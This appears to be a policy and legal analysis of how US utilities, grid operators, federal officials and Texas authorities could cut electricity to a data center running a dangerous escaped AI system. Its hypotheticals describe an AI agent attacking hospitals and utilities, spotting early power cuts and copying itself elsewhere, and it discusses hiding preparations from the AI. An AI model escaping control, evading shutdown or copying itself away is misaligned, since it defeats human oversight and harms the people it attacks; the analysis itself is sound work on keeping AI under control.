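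A smooth ramp requires someone at the data center to turn the computers down, so it is impossible if the operator refuses. A utility acting alone can only cut power in steps, by opening one breaker after another. If it owns the feeders of an eight-building campus that draws 1.2 GW, it could drop about 150 MW at a time. With a minute between steps, the last building would lose power seven minutes after the first. If the data center company owns the substation, the utility may be able to cut power in only two or three steps, or just one.

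Ramping down also gives warning, because an AI system on the campus, or an owner determined to keep it running, would see the first buildings lose power and have several minutes to move copies elsewhere.

It would be better to prepare the grid while the campus is still running at full power, and then cut everything at once. The grid operator can check that enough plants have room to reduce their output, ask battery owners to be ready to charge, and warn neighboring grids to expect extra power. The utility can have crews or control room staff ready to disconnect capacitor banks the moment the breakers open. In July 2026, Dominion took almost four minutes, from the first automatic response to the last manual one, to disconnect its capacitors and connect reactors, which lower the voltage. It could probably do this faster with the sequence planned in advance. These steps won't alert the campus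 as long as the people involved keep quiet and use channels that the AI system can't read.

At least three parties have to cooperate: the utility that opens the breakers, the grid operator that rebalances supply, and the power plant operators who reduce output. Where there is no regional grid operator, one large utility may do most of this itself. Someone would also need to call any nearby nuclear plant, because a reactor that trips can stay off for much longer than the disturbance lasts.

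### Does stability forbid the cut?

Cutting off a single one-gigawatt campus would remove less demand than either grid has already lost without warning and recovered from in minutes. If the danger is urgent, a utility could open the breakers first and let the grid operator react, as PJM did three times in Virginia. Calling the operator first would make the cut safer, but frequency would not be a reason for the operator to refuse. The main uncertainty is local voltage, particularly in places such as Northern Virginia, where other data centers might disconnect too.

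Cutting several campuses together is harder, and the grid does limit how fast it can be done. Under ERCOT's limit, Texas could not safely lose 5 GW at once. Operators would have to cut it in blocks, perhaps of about 1 GW each, and let the frequency recover in between. At the 2022 recovery rate, they would cut the last block about 35 minutes after the first. If the five campuses were spread between Texas and the eastern grid, much of the wait would disappear, because the two grids run at separate frequencies and a cut in one hardly affects the other.

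The hardest case would be shutting down all of Northern Virginia's data centers. The two main clusters, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have drawn as much as 4,248 MW and 2,186 MW, though not necessarily at the same time. Disconnecting both could remove up to about 6,400 MW of demand, well beyond anything PJM has lost so far. The Eastern grid could probably absorb the loss, with frequency rising to roughly 60.2 Hz, but nobody has tested the effect on voltage. Operators would do better to disconnect the clusters in sections, starting with the site running the dangerous system and disconnecting capacitors as they go. At the rate PJM managed in July 2026, that would take about 15 minutes.

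Restoring power also requires care. NERC warns that large loads could cause problems if they reconnect in an uncontrolled way, and advises utilities to write reconnection rates into their agreements with data centers. After an emergency stop, the utility could reconnect the campus one part at a time while power plants increase their output to match.

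## Could the federal government order the cut?

A single campus could lose its supply without endangering the grid, so a dispatcher ordered to cut one off would have little technical reason to refuse. The utility's lawyers would ask whether the person giving the order had the authority to do so. The obvious federal authority is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which the Energy Secretary can use within hours and without a hearing. The Department of Energy uses it far more than it once did. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* lists 39 events between 2000 and October 1, 2026 that led to section 202(c) orders, 23 of them in 2025 or 2026.

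### What section 202(c) covers

The Secretary can act while the United States is at war, or after determining that an emergency exists. The emergency must come from a sudden rise in demand; a shortage of electricity, power plants, transmission lines, or fuel or water for the plants; "or other causes".

The war clause doesn't depend on a shortage, but it may be no easier to use. Congress has not declared war since 1942, lawyers could dispute whether an undeclared conflict counts, and an AI system that has escaped its developer is not an enemy country.

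If an AI agent were hacking hospitals from a campus drawing its usual gigawatt on a mild afternoon, none of the listed shortages would apply, and the government would have to rely on "other causes". Judges usually read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering more things of the same kind, and everything else on this list is a way of running short of electricity. DOE took a similar view in 1981. Its regulations define an emergency as an unexpected inadequate supply of electricity, according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026), a law firm's account of recent litigation. DOE could rewrite that definition, but probably not in time to respond to such an attack.

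Once an emergency exists, the Secretary may require temporary connections between facilities, as well as the generation, delivery, interchange (exchange between neighboring systems) or transmission of electricity. From 2000 to 2024, DOE used only a small part of this authority, ordering power plants to run or temporarily connecting the main Texas grid to its neighbors.

The law limits orders to 90 days only if they may conflict with environmental rules, and DOE can renew those for as long as it considers them necessary. An order to switch off a data center wouldn't normally break a pollution limit, though it might if the campus then ran its diesel generators for longer than their permits allow. DOE used orders to keep two coal units in Virginia available from June 2017 to March 2019 while a utility built a transmission line.

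A company that objects must first ask DOE for a rehearing, normally within 30 days. If DOE doesn't act within another 30 days, the company can treat the request as denied and go to a federal appeals court. Neither step suspends the order unless DOE or the court grants a stay.

The dispute over J.H. Campbell, a Michigan coal plant that was due to retire in May 2025, gives an idea of how long challenges to Department of Energy (DOE) orders can take. DOE issued an order for the plant in August 2025, and opponents requested a rehearing in early September. DOE's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) came on January 21, about two months after the August order's 90-day term had ended. When DOE issued its fifth Campbell order in May 2026, the Michigan Attorney General requested both a stay and a rehearing. The first court ruling on any of the orders delaying plant retirements came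 in September 2026, almost 16 months after the first Campbell order.

A data center owner would face a similar timetable. A court could move faster on an emergency motion, but otherwise the power would stay off during the litigation. The legal weakness of an order would therefore matter mostly before the power was cut, when the utility was deciding whether to obey, and long afterwards, when someone had to pay.

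The government can ask a federal court to enforce an order, and the Act allows civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, before adjustment for inflation. Utilities rarely defy these orders. Even after the court ruled against DOE, Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, said it was still complying with the order then in force, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Appellate Court Kills Trump Bid to Keep 'Old, Expensive, and Dirty'*.

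Cutting off a customer is legally riskier for a utility than keeping a plant open, because the customer can sue. Section 202(c) protects a company from environmental penalties when it obeys an order, but not from claims for breach of contract. The utility would argue that the government order excused the breach, but that argument would be weaker if a court later found the order unlawful.

### Does "delivery" include refusing to deliver?

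No public 202(c) order has required a utility to stop supplying one customer, so both sides would argue from the statute's wording and from other kinds of orders.

The government would begin its case with the phrase "such ... delivery ... as in its judgment will best meet the emergency". This seems to let the Secretary decide who receives power, including by supplying everyone on a line except one campus. During a shortage, sending power to one place means withholding it from another, so an authority over delivery that never allowed withholding would be hard to use. The Congressional Research Service describes the authority as broad enough to require almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates.

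DOE has also stretched the wording. In 2025 it ordered Puerto Rico's utility to clear shrubs around transmission lines. If an order about transmission can cover clearing shrubs, it could also cover opening a breaker. Since May 2025, DOE has told grid operators to "take all measures necessary" to keep certain coal plants available, a phrase quoted in Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026). An order to cut off a data center could use the same phrase and leave the method to the utility.

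A data center would argue that to "require" delivery means to make it happen. The other actions that the Secretary may order also put electricity to use or move it around. The Congressional Research Service notes that DOE's published orders have never tested curtailment even of power plants, which would mean ordering a plant to produce less. An order to cut off a customer would go further, since it would reduce consumption and single out one consumer. The Federal Power Act also leaves retail service to the states.

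The Campbell ruling considerably weakens the government's position. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down DOE's order 3 to 0 (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges limited the power to "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular". The government had argued for a much broader power. Its lawyer, Robert Stander, told the court that Congress had left it to the Secretary alone to decide how much risk was too much, S&P Global reports. The court answered that DOE's reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). DOE also cannot count on judges to defer to its interpretation, because the Supreme Court ended that practice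 in 2024.

The judges were deciding whether an emergency existed, so they did not have to settle what "delivery" means. But if the grid were healthy, the government would lose on the first question, because an attack on hospitals is an emergency but not one of grid reliability.

The government's best way around this would be to show that the AI system itself threatens the grid. An agent with access to a utility's control systems obviously would. An agent that controlled the computers on a gigawatt campus might too, because it could raise and lower the campus's power demand fast enough to disturb the frequency and voltage nearby. Either would be a grid-reliability risk that needs an immediate response. The owner could still argue that the response did not have to come from "DOE in particular", since the utility or the state might be able to act. The government would then have to show that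 neither would do so in time.

The narrow reading would probably win in court, at least in the D.C. Circuit. Other appeals courts can also hear these cases, depending on where the utility is, and could disagree. DOE is still acting as though the question is open. On November 13, two months after the ruling, it issued another order for the Campbell plant, effective until February 12, 2027.

### Utilities that may be exempt

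Section 201(f) exempts the federal government, states, cities and their agencies, and many electric cooperatives from this part of the Act, except where a provision specifically mentions them. Section 202(c) does not mention them, and it is not on the Act's separate list of sections that do apply to them.

The exemption argument would matter in Memphis, where cutting power to xAI's Colossus site would probably involve both the city's utility and the federal Tennessee Valley Authority. If the argument is right, neither would have to obey the order. The President could put pressure on the Authority's directors, whom he appoints, but he has no similar power over the city.

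DOE, however, has applied 202(c) to publicly owned utilities. In June 2026 it ordered the city-owned Orlando Utilities Commission to keep a coal unit available, apparently without a request from a grid operator. It has also sent orders to Puerto Rico's public power authority and, at Guam's request, to Guam's power authority. Supporters of DOE's position can point out that 202(c) refers to "the parties affected" by an order, while other sections name only the public utilities that FERC regulates. They can also argue that a wartime power would make little sense if it excluded every city with its own utility. The Campbell ruling doesn't help either side much because it involved Consumers Energy, an investor-owned company.

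### The 2026 orders on data centers

In January 2026, DOE began using section 202(c) on data centers. Energy Secretary Chris Wright wrote to grid operators on January 22 that he would order backup generators into service if the grid's power plants could not meet demand. ERCOT asked for such an order on January 24, as Winter Storm Fern threatened Texas, and Wright signed *Order No. 202-26-01* that evening.

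The order allowed ERCOT to direct backup generation at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites to run as a last resort before or during an Energy Emergency Alert 3. It covered batteries as well as generators, whether or not they were connected to the grid. It exempted equipment that serves critical needs, including defense sites, hospitals, emergency call centers and water treatment. ERCOT had to tell DOE within a day of directing any generator to run. The order expired at the end of January 27.

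PJM and Duke Energy, which balances its own area in the Carolinas, received similar orders on January 26. Seven grid operators had them by the end of February, and more followed from May onwards. The later ones appear in the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), which the table below condenses:

| Grid operator | When it could call on backup generators |
|---|---|
| PJM | May 18–20 |
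| PJM | June 30–July 7, with one extension |
| PJM | July 14–21 |
| Southwest Power Pool (central US) | July 20–21 |
| Southwest Power Pool | July 26–August 10, with one extension |
| PJM | September 1–8 |
| Duke Energy Carolinas | September 3–8 |
| PJM | September 17–18 |
| Duke Energy Carolinas | September 18–21 |
| PJM | October 13–16 |

The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether any of this equipment ran because of the orders. Each order allowed the grid operator to call on backup supply, so several may have expired unused.

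These orders help a grid that is short of power, but they don't stop an AI system. If a grid operator had used one, the computers would have kept running on the sites' own supply. Virginia's data centers switched to their own supply without any government instruction on July 22, about eight hours after one of the PJM orders expired.

The orders do show that DOE considers customer-owned equipment to be within its authority, which removes one possible objection to an emergency stop. They also show that DOE can act quickly. Wright signed the ERCOT order the same day ERCOT requested it, and DOE issued the PJM order on September 1, the day PJM applied. But in every case the grid operator wanted the order and the data center had little reason to fight it.

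To stop the computers, an order would have to direct the utility to open the breaker and the site to keep its generators off. The second instruction would have to bind the same operator whose refusal had caused the problem. It would also raise the question of whether a power to require generation includes a power to forbid it, this time for the customer's own generators.

### Other emergency powers

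Several other federal powers might apply. The times in the table are rough estimates for a government that had not prepared the paperwork beforehand.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Likely time | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215A | A cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm that endangers the grid | The President, then the Energy Secretary | Hours to two days | The grid itself must be in danger |
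| Defense Production Act | A national defense need | The President, or the Energy Secretary for energy | Days to weeks | Its purpose is to share out scarce supplies |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | An unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | The President | Days | It needs a foreign connection |
| Court injunction | A lawsuit that shows likely illegality and irreparable harm | A federal judge | Hours without opposition, weeks with it | It needs a legal claim and someone to sue |

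Section 215A, which Congress added to the Federal Power Act in 2015, is the closest fit when the AI system is attacking the grid. The President must first declare a "grid security emergency" in writing. The Secretary of Energy may then order whatever emergency measures the Secretary judges necessary to protect or restore the reliability of critical electric infrastructure. These orders can bind any owner, operator or user of that infrastructure. A gigawatt campus connected to the transmission system is a user, so the Secretary could direct an order to the data center company as well as the utility. City-owned utilities are not exempt, because the Act lists section 215A among the provisions that apply to them. An order lasts up to 15 days, and the President can extend it with a new declaration.

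A cyberattack run by an AI system would qualify under the definition if it was a malicious act, carried out by electronic communication, that could disrupt devices or networks essential to the grid's reliability, and if it actually disrupted them with significant adverse effects on reliability. Imminent danger of both the act and the disruption would also be enough.

Congress did not require the malicious act to come from a person, though a company's lawyer might still argue that software cannot act maliciously. Few judges would want to overrule a President on that point while an agent was inside a utility's control room. The requirement of danger to the grid is much harder to meet. An agent that had broken into a utility's billing system might not meet it, and one that was attacking hospitals or stealing money would not, even if it was doing more harm.

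If the definition did apply, disconnecting the campus that ran the agent would be a natural way to protect the grid. DOE adopted procedures for such orders in 2018, but they are probably untested, since no President appears to have declared a grid security emergency.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put defense orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. Its definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. Although DOE's rules for energy allow directives that require a company to stop an activity, they reserve allocation mainly for cases where supply is too small to meet defense needs, and they forbid using it to ration goods or services at the retail level. Selling electricity to a data center is usually a retail service, and in mild weather there may be no shortage to justify allocation.

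The government could perhaps use the Defense Production Act to treat computing capacity, rather than electricity, as the scarce resource, and order the data center to give up its machines for a defense purpose such as containing the attack. That is a strained use of the law, and the order would go to the company that was already refusing. The Act protects people who comply from liability for damages, which would reassure a worried utility. Congress renews the main powers for limited periods, so officials would have to check that they were still in force.

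Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most US sanctions, the President can declare a national emergency and then block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. The government could use this power to forbid anyone to supply a foreign group that rented American computers for an AI agent. Presidents have kept a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in place since 2015, so a relevant declaration already exists.

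It would be a poor fit for an American model that an American company runs in Indiana. Many AI companies have foreign investors, and the government could claim that this gives foreigners an interest in the property. But the threat must also come wholly or largely from outside the United States, and a threat from an agent developed and run in the United States does not meet that condition.

An older power in the Communications Act lets the President close facilities for wire communication during a war or a threat of war. Using it would cut the data center's network connection but leave its electricity on. That might be more useful than cutting power if an AI agent is acting on other people's systems, but the wartime condition is again an obstacle.

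The President could also act without a statute, as Harry Truman did in April 1952 when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later. An AI emergency might be over by then, but a utility aware of the ruling would know that a presidential order alone might not protect it.

### Going to court

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, and without hearing the other side if the government shows that waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Such an order normally lasts up to 14 days. Judges can also approve search and seizure warrants by telephone, and federal agents with such a warrant could enter the building and take control of the machines directly.

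A useful precedent dates from April 2011, when the Justice Department asked a federal court in Connecticut for permission to take over the servers that controlled Coreflood, a large network of hijacked computers. The court agreed, and the government's replacement server then sent the infected machines a command to stop running the malicious program. The government sued the criminals as unnamed defendants, so it did not have to identify them. It relied on laws that let the Attorney General go to court to stop fraud and illegal interception.

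An AI case could follow the same route if the agent was committing fraud. However, computer crime and fraud laws require a person with knowledge or intent, and a company whose agent has escaped its control may have neither. That defense weakens if officials tell the company what its machines are doing and it keeps them running. The government could also rely on an 1895 case in which the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a rail strike without pointing to a specific statute, though courts don't often extend that decision.

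The utility is a separate problem, since it has done nothing wrong. An injunction binds the defendant and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with the defendant, and selling someone electricity is not usually acting in concert. The government would have to name the utility in the lawsuit or use the All Writs Act, which lets courts order outsiders to help carry out their decisions. In 1977, the Supreme Court upheld an order under this Act that made a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialed. A utility is in a similar position because it is a regulated company, opening a breaker is a small burden, and the government cannot easily cut the power without its help.

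All this takes longer if the owner contests the order. In February 2016, a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's phone. Apple contested the order, and nearly six weeks later, before the dispute was resolved, the FBI withdrew because it had found another way in. A judge would move faster during an attack on hospitals. But the government would still have to explain what the agent was, where it was running, and why cutting the power would help, and the company's engineers might dispute each point.

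### Is the Brown University finding right?

In a white paper published by Brown University on October 28, 2026, Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the United States had to stop an escaped AI system tomorrow by cutting its power, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law". They see the courts as the realistic route when private companies do not act voluntarily, and cutting grid power as a weak backstop at best. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) describes the problem as mainly legal, with added technical obstacles, and warns that an agent might copy itself elsewhere before a court process finished.

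Existing federal statutes mostly do not fit an order to cut power to an AI data center. Section 202(c) works quickly, but a court that followed the Campbell ruling would probably hold that it does not cover a dangerous computer when the grid is working normally. The Defense Production Act and the economic powers are slower and fit even less well.

The finding is a little too strong in two cases. If the grid itself is attacked, section 215A gives the President and the Secretary a lawful and fairly quick way to act. Colgan and colleagues' own hypothetical agent gets into utilities as well as hospitals, and its intrusion might count as such an attack if it threatened the systems that run the grid. A judge could also act both lawfully and swiftly by issuing a restraining order without hearing the company, provided that the government had a sound legal claim and could name the site.

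Officials can also do more in practice than the law allows. A Secretary willing to lose in court a year later could sign a 202(c) order in an afternoon, and the record of the past two years suggests many utilities would comply. Colgan and colleagues partly allow for this. They set aside emergencies that threaten civilization, in which people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, and focus on a moderately dangerous system, where officials would hesitate. A legally doubtful order is also least useful in that case, because the utility and the data center would both have time to consult lawyers.

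The government could narrow the gap without new legislation. DOE could ask the Justice Department for an opinion on how far "delivery" and "other causes" extend. It could also draft an order and a court application in advance, and find out which of the largest sites depend on utilities that might claim an exemption.

### Bills before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, is the best known of the current bills. It would bind AI developers, so a utility would have no new duty to disconnect anyone and no new protection if it did. The bill would help if a developer was willing to stop its system but had never built a way to do so, and much less if copies were running on someone else's machines.

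The AI Emergency Button Act is also before Congress. The effect of any such bill depends on who has to act when an official presses the button. If only the developer does, the government is no better off when the developer cannot or will not comply. Colgan and colleagues make a similar criticism of current proposals in general, saying that they concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

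Two other bills deal with electricity, and both would narrow the Energy Secretary's emergency power. S. 4337, the No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act, would let DOE delay a plant's retirement only when the grid operator asked for it and nothing else could meet the emergency. The Energy Bills Relief Act, H.R. 7977, would limit the power to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months, and end every order after 90 days. An ongoing AI emergency could meet that timing test. But as the Congressional Research Service describes them, neither bill would settle whether the Secretary may cut off a customer's power.

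All four bills were still pending in December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce them again.

A bill letting the federal government order the cut would need to do several things that no existing power does in combination. It would have to allow a cut because an AI system is dangerous, even when electricity is plentiful, and name the official who decides. It would have to bind all utilities, including city-owned ones and cooperatives, cover the site's own generators, and protect the utility from being sued for obeying. It would also have to give the data center a quick hearing after the cut, since the official might have picked the wrong building.

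## What does Texas's 2025 law let the grid operator switch off?

Texas lawmakers wrote Senate Bill 6 with the February 2021 blackout in mind. More than 200 people died in that winter storm, and millions of Texans had no heat while industrial sites kept their power, according to O'Donovan's *Memories of deadly winter blackouts haunt the Texas data center boom*. In June 2024, the head of ERCOT told legislators that demand would nearly double by 2030, largely because of data centers. Republican state senators Phil King and Charles Schwertner then drafted the bill so that utilities could cut off data centers in the next shortage.

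The data center industry objected to the bill. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, warned that even a momentary power interruption could have serious consequences for customers such as hospitals, police forces and banks. Crusoe and Lancium, partners in the Stargate campus at Abilene, also raised concerns. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, and Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 20, 2025, making Texas the first state to pass such a law.

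### What the law covers

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* contains four separate ways to reduce a data center's demand on the grid:

| Provision | Which sites | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load-shedding duty | Customers at transmission voltage that connected after December 31, 2025 | While utilities are shedding load | The utility can cut the site's power |
| Backup clause | New or expanded loads above 75 MW whose backup generation can carry at least half the site | Just before or during an Energy Emergency Alert | The site runs its backup or uses less power |
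| Co-location clause | New loads above 75 MW that share a meter with an existing power plant | During events that the state utility commission specifies | The site may have to use less power |
| Paid service | Volunteers with a demand of at least 75 MW | In an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice | The site uses less power until the emergency ends |

The load-shedding duty comes closest to an off switch. It has no size threshold, and Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* reads it as covering every non-critical customer at transmission voltage. On that reading, a 30 MW site connected directly to a transmission line would be covered, but a 60 MW site on local distribution lines would not. This matters for AI systems already in service, which can run at smaller sites. City-owned utilities and cooperatives must also comply,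 so Texas avoids the argument over exemptions that makes the reach of the federal emergency power uncertain.

The law exempts critical natural gas facilities and critical load industrial customers. Texas law uses the second term for sites where losing power would endanger people on the premises. A data center would have trouble qualifying, because the hospitals Diorio warned about are not on its premises.

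The connection date leaves a bigger gap. Part of the Abilene campus was running before the end of 2025, so the duty may cover only its later buildings, or none of them if the whole campus counts as one connection. The law's reach will grow as companies connect new sites. In September 2026, ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in the top tier of its connection queue, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 gigawatts. Many of the projects may never be built, but even a third of their capacity would put about 22 gigawatts under the duty.

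The utility must have a protocol for cutting each covered customer's load during load shedding, and any necessary equipment must be installed before the site connects. According to the Texas Legislature's official bill analysis, the customer must install that equipment. The law does not specify the type of equipment. If the utility had a breaker in its own station, it could cut the power without the data center's cooperation. A signal to the data center's control system might also satisfy the wording, but the data center's staff could ignore it.

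The backup clause covers only generators that cannot export power to the ERCOT grid. A 1,000 MW campus falls under it with 500 MW of diesel generators but not with 450 MW. A campus with gas turbines that can sell power to the grid may fall outside it. Customers must tell their utility about their backup generators, and the utility must pass the information to ERCOT. This could help in an AI emergency, since officials need to know which sites would keep running after a cut.

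The co-location clause covers data centers that set up beside a power plant and take its output before it reaches the grid. If an 800 MW gas plant agreed to supply a new 500 MW data center next door, the grid would receive only 300 MW. The law requires the plant to be able to give the grid all 800 MW again when ERCOT expects an emergency, and the data center would then have to use less power, run its own backup or draw from the grid. ERCOT has 120 days to study each deal, and the commission has another 60 to decide. If the commission misses its deadline, the deal goes ahead without conditions.

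The clause applies only to plants that had registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generators by September 1, 2025. It exempts a plant if the data center's parent company already owned most of it at the start of 2025.

### A Texas shortage, stage by stage

Suppose a data center campus near Waco, connected in March 2026, draws 1,000 MW and has 600 MW of diesel generators. The following winter, a cold front freezes gas wells and power plants begin to fail. ERCOT monitors its reserves, the capacity that can respond immediately if a large plant stops. *ERCOT Operations* (Butler, 2026) gives the reserve levels for the early stages of the emergency, and Senate Bill 6 sets out most of the later stages.

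1. **The day before.** ERCOT can call on customers in the new paid service, once that service exists. The Waco campus has not signed up.
2. **Reserves fall below 3,100 MW and cannot recover within 30 minutes.** ERCOT asks registered volunteers to reduce their demand within half an hour. In June 2026, it was still building the system for this.
3. **Reserves fall below 3,000 MW.** ERCOT announces a Watch and can call on customers with emergency contracts, who have 10 or 30 minutes to respond.
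4. **Just before or during an Energy Emergency Alert.** After using all its market services except those that hold the frequency steady, ERCOT can invoke the backup clause. It directs the utility, which tells the campus to run its generators or use less power. The campus starts its diesels, which take over 600 MW. All the computers stay on.
5. **Energy Emergency Alert 3.** ERCOT tells each utility how much load to shed. The local utility consults the campus if there is time, then opens the breaker. The campus loses the 400 MW it was still drawing from the grid, and the diesels keep the rest running.
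6. **Recovery.** As reserves return, ERCOT allows the utilities to reconnect customers. The law sets no minimum or maximum length for the outage.

The Waco campus would have lost less than half its power, and only in the worst stage. Senate Bill 6 treats generators as a way to protect the grid, so it doesn't let anyone order them off. It also doesn't require utilities to cut power to data centers before homes. Tyler Norris, a fellow at Duke University, told O'Donovan that he expects pressure to cut data centers first anyway, except where a data center serves national security.

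The notice periods get shorter as the shortage gets worse. Volunteers in the paid service get a day's notice. The law requires only "reasonable notice" under the backup clause and sets no notice period for load shedding. A utility's control room could therefore open the Waco breaker within minutes of ERCOT's instruction.

### From law to working rules

The law left most of the details to the Public Utility Commission of Texas. The commission's slides (2025) describe separate rulemaking projects for connection standards, demand forecasts and co-location. By early December 2026, some of the rules were in force and others were still drafts.

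The commission published its draft connection standards on March 12, 2026 (Boldt, 2026, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). The standards deal mainly with costs, deposits and disclosure. A draft contract the commission's staff issued on November 5 relies on them, which suggests that the commission has either adopted them or expects to soon. The contract would apply to every new large load in the ERCOT region, and comments on it are due by December 14.

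ERCOT is writing the rules for the cuts. Its *Workshop to share proposed operational framework for implementing SB6-related Large Load curtailments* (2026) announced an October 6 meeting about draft rules for the backup and co-location clauses. ERCOT had not yet formally filed the drafts. It is also building software, the Large Load Curtailment Manager, to send instructions to large customers when ERCOT expects tight supply. The first version covers data centers beside power plants, and sites with large backup generators will be added later.

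Butler mentions that ERCOT might also add a category for large loads that affect the stability limits on particular groups of transmission lines. This would be useful for an emergency stop because lines can reach those limits even when the state as a whole has plenty of power. However, ERCOT would still be acting to protect the grid, and it couldn't use this category to switch off a site far from a constrained line.

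The companies and the state disagree about notice and payment. Levy reports in *US Grids Shift Strategy Under Data Center Strain* that the Data Center Coalition wants flexible standards, because some sites cannot switch to backup power as quickly as others, and wants ERCOT to pay sites that shut down voluntarily. Data center operators also said they had not planned to use their backup generators to help the grid. But Clif Lange of the South Texas Electric Cooperative told the commission that the state has to shed load as quickly as possible in extreme weather.

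Under Senate Bill 6, customers that join the paid service get money and a day's warning. The law provides no payment for sites that ERCOT calls on under the backup clause or that lose power in load shedding.

On July 9, 2026, the commission also approved the rules on staying connected through voltage dips, according to ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026). Utility Dive, citing a summary by Kenteel Engineering, reports that the rules normally give a site that fails to stay connected months to investigate and fix the problem, but that ERCOT can order the site off the grid if it judges that continued operation poses an imminent risk to reliability. ERCOT can then keep the site off until the customer proves that it complies. The Data Center Coalition disputed the commission's authority in its comments on the rules.

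### Would any of this work on a mild day?

Now put the AI agent that is attacking hospitals on a campus outside Dallas, on a mild afternoon.

The load-shedding duty would not apply, because no utility would be shedding load. ERCOT could not easily fake a shortage, since it publishes its reserves and any power trader could see that they were adequate. Before using the backup clause, ERCOT would have to deploy market services that the grid didn't need, and the campus could then switch to its diesel generators. The paid service is voluntary and takes a day.

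The co-location clause has the loosest wording. The commission can approve a deal on condition that the data center reduces its load "during certain events", which the law doesn't list. The commission could try to count an order from a named official during an AI emergency as one of these events. But any condition must be necessary to maintain the reliability of the grid, so the company could challenge this one. The clause also applies only to new deals with existing power plants, which leaves out most of the state's data centers.

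The disconnection power in the July rules fits better because it isn't tied to a shortage and has no fixed end date. ERCOT could probably use it if the agent was switching the campus's computers on and off to disturb the grid. An attack on hospitals would not meet the test for disconnection, however much harm it did. Most existing sites are exempt from the voltage rules, and their owners would argue that the disconnection power doesn't cover them either. If the campus had failed a voltage test in the past, ERCOT might cite that as a reason to disconnect it, but a judge would probably treat it as a pretext.

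Still, the law would make a cut easier to carry out. A campus that connected after 2025 should have a written protocol and working equipment for disconnecting it, and ERCOT should have a record of its generators. A utility that received a lawful order from someone other than ERCOT could use these the same day.

The legal gap would be fairly simple to close. The legislature, which next meets in regular session in January 2027, could extend the load-shedding duty to cover an order from a named official when a computing system threatens life or critical infrastructure. It would also have to deal with the generators and with sites that connected before 2026. The commission could close part of the gap sooner by adding a similar term to the standard contract, but that would bind only new customers.

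### The August 2026 pause

The state's electricity agencies have already responded quickly to Abbott. On August 3, 2026, he told the commission and ERCOT to audit data center projects and stop connecting new ones until the audit was complete. The same day, ERCOT postponed its first group study of large projects and paused approvals to switch on data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more.

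The pause applies to new connections, not to campuses already running, so it would help in an AI emergency only if a developer had built a dangerous new cluster and was waiting for permission to switch it on. It may also miss about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region and sites that run entirely on their own power, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026).

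The audit itself could be more useful. It covers each project's power use, any on-site power plants, and who owns and controls the project, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). An official trying to stop a site would need the same information, but the audit includes only projects that are not yet connected.

In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data centers. That pause ended in mid-November, but as of November 28 there was no public sign that ERCOT had resumed grid approvals. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due on December 10, and the commission plans to discuss them a week later.

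### Could the governor order a running campus cut off?

To stop a running campus, Abbott would probably need the Texas Disaster Act of 1975. The Act lets the governor declare a disaster when widespread or severe harm has occurred or is imminent, and it lists cybersecurity events among the possible causes. An AI agent shutting down Texas hospitals would fit that description much better than anything in Senate Bill 6. The governor can issue a declaration within hours, and it lasts up to 30 days unless he renews it.

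During a declared disaster, the governor's orders have the force of law. He can suspend state agency rules that would delay the response, control who enters the disaster area and occupies buildings there, and take over private property if the state compensates the owner. None of these powers explicitly covers cutting off an electricity customer. The power to take over property comes closest, because the state could use it to operate the utility's breaker or to take control of the data center, including its generators. The governor can also restrict the sale and transport of combustible materials, which might stop a campus from refilling its diesel tanks.

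Abbott used the Act broadly during the pandemic. In March 2020 he closed gyms, bars and restaurant dining rooms across the state. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court sided with him after local governments challenged his ban on mask mandates. Disconnecting one data center would arguably be a smaller step than closing thousands of businesses for weeks.

The Act has weak points. Violating an emergency order can bring a fine of up to $1,000 or 180 days in jail, which would hardly deter a company with a gigawatt campus, so the order should go to the utility. A private utility would want to know whether the state would protect it if the data center sued. The declaration must also name the threatened area. If the agent ran near Dallas but was attacking hospitals in Ohio, the governor would have to argue that Texas was in danger too, perhaps because the agent could attack Texas hospitals next.

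If an attack harms Texans, the Disaster Act is probably the fastest lawful way to cut power to a Texas data center, and it doesn't depend on the condition of the grid. Nobody appears to have used it to disconnect a single customer, so the governor's lawyers should draft the order and agree on its wording with the utilities before they need it.

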